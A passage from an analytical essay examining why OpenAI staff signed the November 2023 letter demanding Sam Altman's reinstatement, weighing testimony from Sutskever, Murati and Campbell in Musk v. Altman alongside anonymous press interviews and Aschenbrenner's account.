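| Altman returns | Altman returned as chief executive but had no board seat until 2024 |
| Brockman returns | Brockman returned to the company without a board seat |
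| Two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd" | Taylor joined as chair, and Summers joined too; Hurd did not |
| No demand for an inquiry | Altman accepted an inquiry into his conduct |

Altman was therefore back in charge, but he faced an investigation into his conduct before his dismissal, as Meyer (2023) noted the next morning in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*. D'Angelo's place on the board also mattered, because he had voted to dismiss Altman and knew the reasons. Without him, the new directors would have had to learn them from people who had left or from Altman's side. These were real concessions, which suggests that the three directors still had bargaining power after 747 people had signed the letter, since no new board could be formed without their consent.

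### The letter's share in the outcome

Investors and Microsoft had pressed for Altman's return before Sunday night, but the directors appointed Shear anyway. Within hours, Nadella announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman, and the staff letter began to circulate. Nobody can measure the two events' effects on the board separately, because they came so close together and the signers' threat to leave relied on Microsoft's offer.

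The letter and the offer would each probably have put less pressure on the board alone. Without the letter, Nadella would have hired two men who had already left OpenAI, plus an unknown number of colleagues, and the directors might have thought the company could survive that. Without the offer, the signers could still have resigned, and Salesforce and others were keen to hire them, but they would probably have gone to different companies. Toner's testimony supports this reading, because she described the offer as making the employees' threat more believable, not as a separate reason to give in.

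The terms of the settlement are weaker evidence of the signers' influence. Taylor's name had come up in Sunday's talks, before the signers had a final text, so he might well have joined the board without the letter. Hurd, the other person the signers suggested, did not join. They seem to have had much more influence over whether Altman came back than over who would supervise him. On Tuesday, Altman asked Microsoft's executives about the names proposed for the board.

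## What signers later said about signing

On the day of the letter, signers spoke as a group. Noam Brown, the research scientist who had warned that there would be no OpenAI left to govern, said the staff were united. Signers needed the directors to believe this, so his statement is weak evidence of why any individual signed.

Later accounts are more varied. Three signers testified about that week in *Musk v. Altman*: Sutskever, Murati and safety researcher Rosie Campbell. Several current and former employees spoke anonymously to Business Insider in December 2023, and a researcher who had refused to sign gave his account in a podcast interview in June 2024.

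Testimony has an advantage over interviews because witnesses can be prosecuted for lying and cross-examined. But the lawyers were arguing about whether Altman was trustworthy and whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, so they had little reason to ask why hundreds of employees had signed. The trial ended on 18 May 2026, when an advisory jury decided in under two hours that Musk had sued too late and the judge agreed (Michigan Public, 2026). The court therefore made no finding on whose account of November 2023 was right.

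### Sutskever's change of sides

Sutskever first explained himself in public on the Monday he signed. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Hires Altman and Employees Threaten to Leave if Altman Doesn't Return* quotes him as saying, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He promised to do everything he could to "reunite the company", but did not say that he had been wrong about Altman.

At Sutskever's deposition on 1 October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer read him a line from a *Wall Street Journal* article reporting that he had expected employees to cheer Altman's removal. Sutskever denied that, but said he had not expected strong feelings against it either. Asked why, he replied only, "That's what I thought." The reaction evidently surprised him, and within three days he had signed the letter.

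At the trial on 11 May 2026, Sutskever told the jury that he had put his life into OpenAI and "didn't want it to be destroyed", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He still defended the decision to dismiss Altman, arguing that a company whose executives lack correct information is unlikely to reach "any grand goal", but he criticised how the board had carried it out. He had described haste and inexperience in his deposition, and he now added that his fellow directors had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good".

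Sutskever could think Altman was a bad chief executive and still prefer OpenAI under Altman to no OpenAI at all. His signature is therefore poor evidence that he had changed his mind about Altman, although some employees who saw his name on the list must have thought he had.

Sutskever's denial that he was worried about his equity covers only the Saturday after the dismissal. Musk's lawyer had directed him to that day when he said, "I was not concerned." He signed on Monday, after Microsoft's offer, when the company looked much closer to collapse. The lawyer began a second question about his equity "at the time that", then withdrew it, and nobody got Sutskever to say whether he was worried on the day he signed.

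He had a large interest in OpenAI's survival in any case, and still does. According to The Star, he testified that his stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion by the trial. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Musk's lawyers asked the judge to treat him as a hostile witness because of the stake. She refused, but gave both sides more freedom in questioning him.

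However, he had left OpenAI in 2024 to found a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, and by the time of the deposition he had not spoken to Altman for most of a year. His testimony supported Musk's case on Altman's fitness to lead and OpenAI's case on whether Musk's donations had come with special promises. If he had simply been protecting his shares, he would probably have been kinder to Altman. But signing the letter was a way to save both the company and his stake, and his testimony can't show which of these motivated him.

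### What Murati has not explained

Murati's name was first on the list, and her account is the hardest to follow. The jury saw her recorded testimony on 6 May 2026. By then she had left OpenAI and co-founded a competing AI start-up. She also had a reputation to protect, since both Altman's supporters and the former directors had reason to feel let down by her.

Mira Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person", and that he was sometimes deceptive with her and others. But she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever described the same fear, but Murati had been much closer to the staff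 that weekend.

Her written complaints from September 2022 partly support her. As Field describes the document, she asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly and suggested that he "get informed" before stepping in. She was asking a difficult boss to change. She likewise testified that she had been asking him to "lead with clarity" and not undermine her.

But she also supplied most of the evidence for Sutskever's memo. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", so if he is right, she knew what the material might be used for. He may have done most of the talking, and the press reports of his testimony don't record what she said. Even so, although she wanted Altman to stay, she had helped build the case against him and then asked the directors to justify acting on it.

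Her request for a fuller justification is also odd because, in the early hours of Monday, she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". She may have asked before the directors explained, or she may have wanted something she could show the staff, which would fit the letter's complaint about missing written evidence.

Toner was less generous, testifying that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the dismissal. Toner had lost her board seat and had an obvious reason to blame a colleague who, as she saw it, had encouraged the directors and then abandoned them. Her description also fits only part of the weekend, because by Sunday Murati was trying to get the directors to resign.

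Murati may have wanted the board to restrain Altman and been dismayed when it fired him, or she may have accepted the firing until she saw what it was doing to the company. Her published testimony doesn't make clear what she expected the directors to do with her evidence, when she decided that Altman had to come back, or why she kept her part in the affair from her own team. Employees who saw her name at the top of the letter could hardly have known that she had been one of Altman's main critics.

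### Threatening to go where nobody wanted to go

Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on preparing for AI that exceeds human abilities. She told the jury on 7 May 2026 that she signed only because she feared that, without Altman, OpenAI's employees would end up at Microsoft, which she believed would care even less about safety. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* quotes her as saying she understood that Altman's return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate".

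So Campbell signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft because she wanted to avoid working there. That was a reasonable risk if she thought the directors would give in. If they had refused, though, the letter would have made a move to Microsoft more likely, because it showed Microsoft and her colleagues that nearly everyone was prepared to go.

Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness. She had left OpenAI at the end of 2024, when it dissolved her team. Her testimony that she had not signed out of confidence in Altman suited their case, but she also said that Musk's own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, she worried after Altman's return that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Those directors were appointed as a result of a demand in the letter, which suggests that she had accepted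 the letter as a whole.

The employees who talked to Business Insider in December 2023 had practical objections to joining Microsoft. According to Sohail's summary of the interviews, *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, several current and former staff called the move a bluff to get Altman back. One current employee said that no one wanted to work at Microsoft, which they called the slowest of the big companies, and another doubted that Microsoft would pay people for the equity they gave up. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) also gives bureaucracy and lost money as the main objections.

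Anonymity let these people speak more frankly than they could have under their own names, but it makes their remarks hard to evaluate. Some had left the company and may never have signed the letter. They were also speaking after they had won, when calling the threat a bluff carried no risk and may have sounded cleverer than admitting they had been frightened. Still, their remarks fit Campbell's testimony well.

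According to Sohail, one unnamed employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. This is among the clearest statements anyone has made of a financial motive. Others who thought the same had little reason to tell a reporter.

### Pressure, and the people who refused

Some of Business Insider's interviewees also said they had felt pressure to sign. If long-serving employees drafted the letter, as the same outlet reported, a junior colleague would have found it harder to refuse. McCauley, one of the directors, testified that the board had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup." She did not claim to have heard a call herself.

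Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had not signed the letter "despite pressure to do so". He did not say who had applied the pressure or how.

Aschenbrenner agreed with much of what the signers wanted. By Monday morning he thought the directors should probably resign, because they had lost the employees' trust. He objected that the letter "didn't call for an independent board". This is hard to reconcile with its demand for two new lead independent directors. He may have meant that a board with two such members could still have a majority close to Altman, or he may have misremembered the letter seven months later.

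Aschenbrenner was not a neutral witness either, as he had good reason to be angry with OpenAI. Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported his dismissal earlier that year, citing a person with knowledge of the matter. He disputed the allegation, saying that the supposed leak was a document on safety planning he had sent to three outside researchers. He said OpenAI told him that a memo he had written about its poor security was a major reason for his dismissal. He also said he had turned down close to a million dollars of equity because he would not sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Not signing left him free to criticise the company.

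It is unclear how many others refused. Patel suggested about eight, and Aschenbrenner answered, "Not that many people," which could mean that eight was right or that it was too high. The Financial Times reported 747 signers out of 770 at the end of Monday, which leaves 23 who had not signed. If only eight refused, the other 15 may have signed later, or they may have been on leave or out of reach. Aschenbrenner named the two most senior people who did not sign as Andrej and Jan, presumably the researcher Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever. Both had left OpenAI by the time of the interview.

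In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi argued from the departures of non-signers that if the company froze out and punished those who refused, many others probably signed to protect themselves, and a 95 per cent approval figure means nothing. He has a point about the figure, but the departures are weaker support for it than he suggests. Nobody signing on Monday could have known what would happen to non-signers months later. Sutskever, Murati and Campbell all signed, and they had also left by the end of 2024.

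Aschenbrenner's own case fits Zvi's argument better. He said that before OpenAI dismissed him, a lawyer questioned him about his loyalty to the company and what he did "during the OpenAI board events". If that is accurate, someone at OpenAI still cared months later about which side an employee had taken.

Toner had made a similar claim a few weeks before, in an interview that Hetzner described as her first extensive remarks since the affair. She said employees had feared retaliation if they opposed Altman and had also feared that the company would collapse. Toner was a director, not a signer, and this explanation lets her treat the letter as something other than a verdict on the board. But her point about the fear of collapse agrees with what all three signers later said under oath.

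The evidence for the first half is thinner. Sutskever's memo had a section headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", so the accusation predated the letter. But it again rested largely on Murati's material, and most employees had never seen the memo. If they feared retaliation, it was because of their own experience or office talk, and neither left much of a record.

### Which motives the accounts support

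| Motive | Who supports it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to Altman | Brown and the employees who posted in support that week | Public statements made during a negotiation |
| Anger at the process | The letter itself; Sutskever's criticism of the board; Aschenbrenner, who did not sign | Sutskever voiced his criticism later, and gave a different reason for signing |
| Money | Business Insider's interviewees | Anonymous; Sutskever denied worrying about his equity on the Saturday |
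| Fear for the company | Sutskever, Murati and Campbell, all under oath; Toner | The first three all had some interest in how the jury saw them |
| Safety | Campbell | One person, called by Musk's side |
| Pressure from colleagues | Business Insider's interviewees; Aschenbrenner; Toner, on retaliation | Few details of who applied it |

Fear for the company is the best-supported motive for signing, because three people with different interests described it under oath. Loyalty to Altman looks weaker, but these accounts probably understate it. Musk's lawyers wanted witnesses who had criticised Altman, and reporters were more interested in signers with private doubts than in those who meant what they had signed. Employees who simply wanted Altman back had already said so by signing on Monday and had nothing to add.

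The motives also overlapped. Campbell's fear for OpenAI was largely about safety, and an employee with unsold units could worry about both the company and money without being able to say which mattered more.

We can't tell from the list of names how common each motive was, because everyone signed the same text and nobody gave a reason. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of the 770 employees admired Altman and half had doubts about him but feared for the company or their savings. If 381 of the 385 admirers and 366 of the 385 doubters signed, the letter would have 747 names. It would also have 747 names if there were only 77 admirers, of whom 76 signed, and 671 of the 693 doubters signed. The directors would have seen the same total whether half the staff admired Altman or only a tenth did.

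A smaller total might have been more informative, because it would have shown that people with doubts felt able to refuse. It also matters when each person signed. The first hundred signers took some risk, since the directors might still have won and remembered their names. By Monday afternoon more than 700 people had signed, and it was riskier to be one of the few employees who hadn't.
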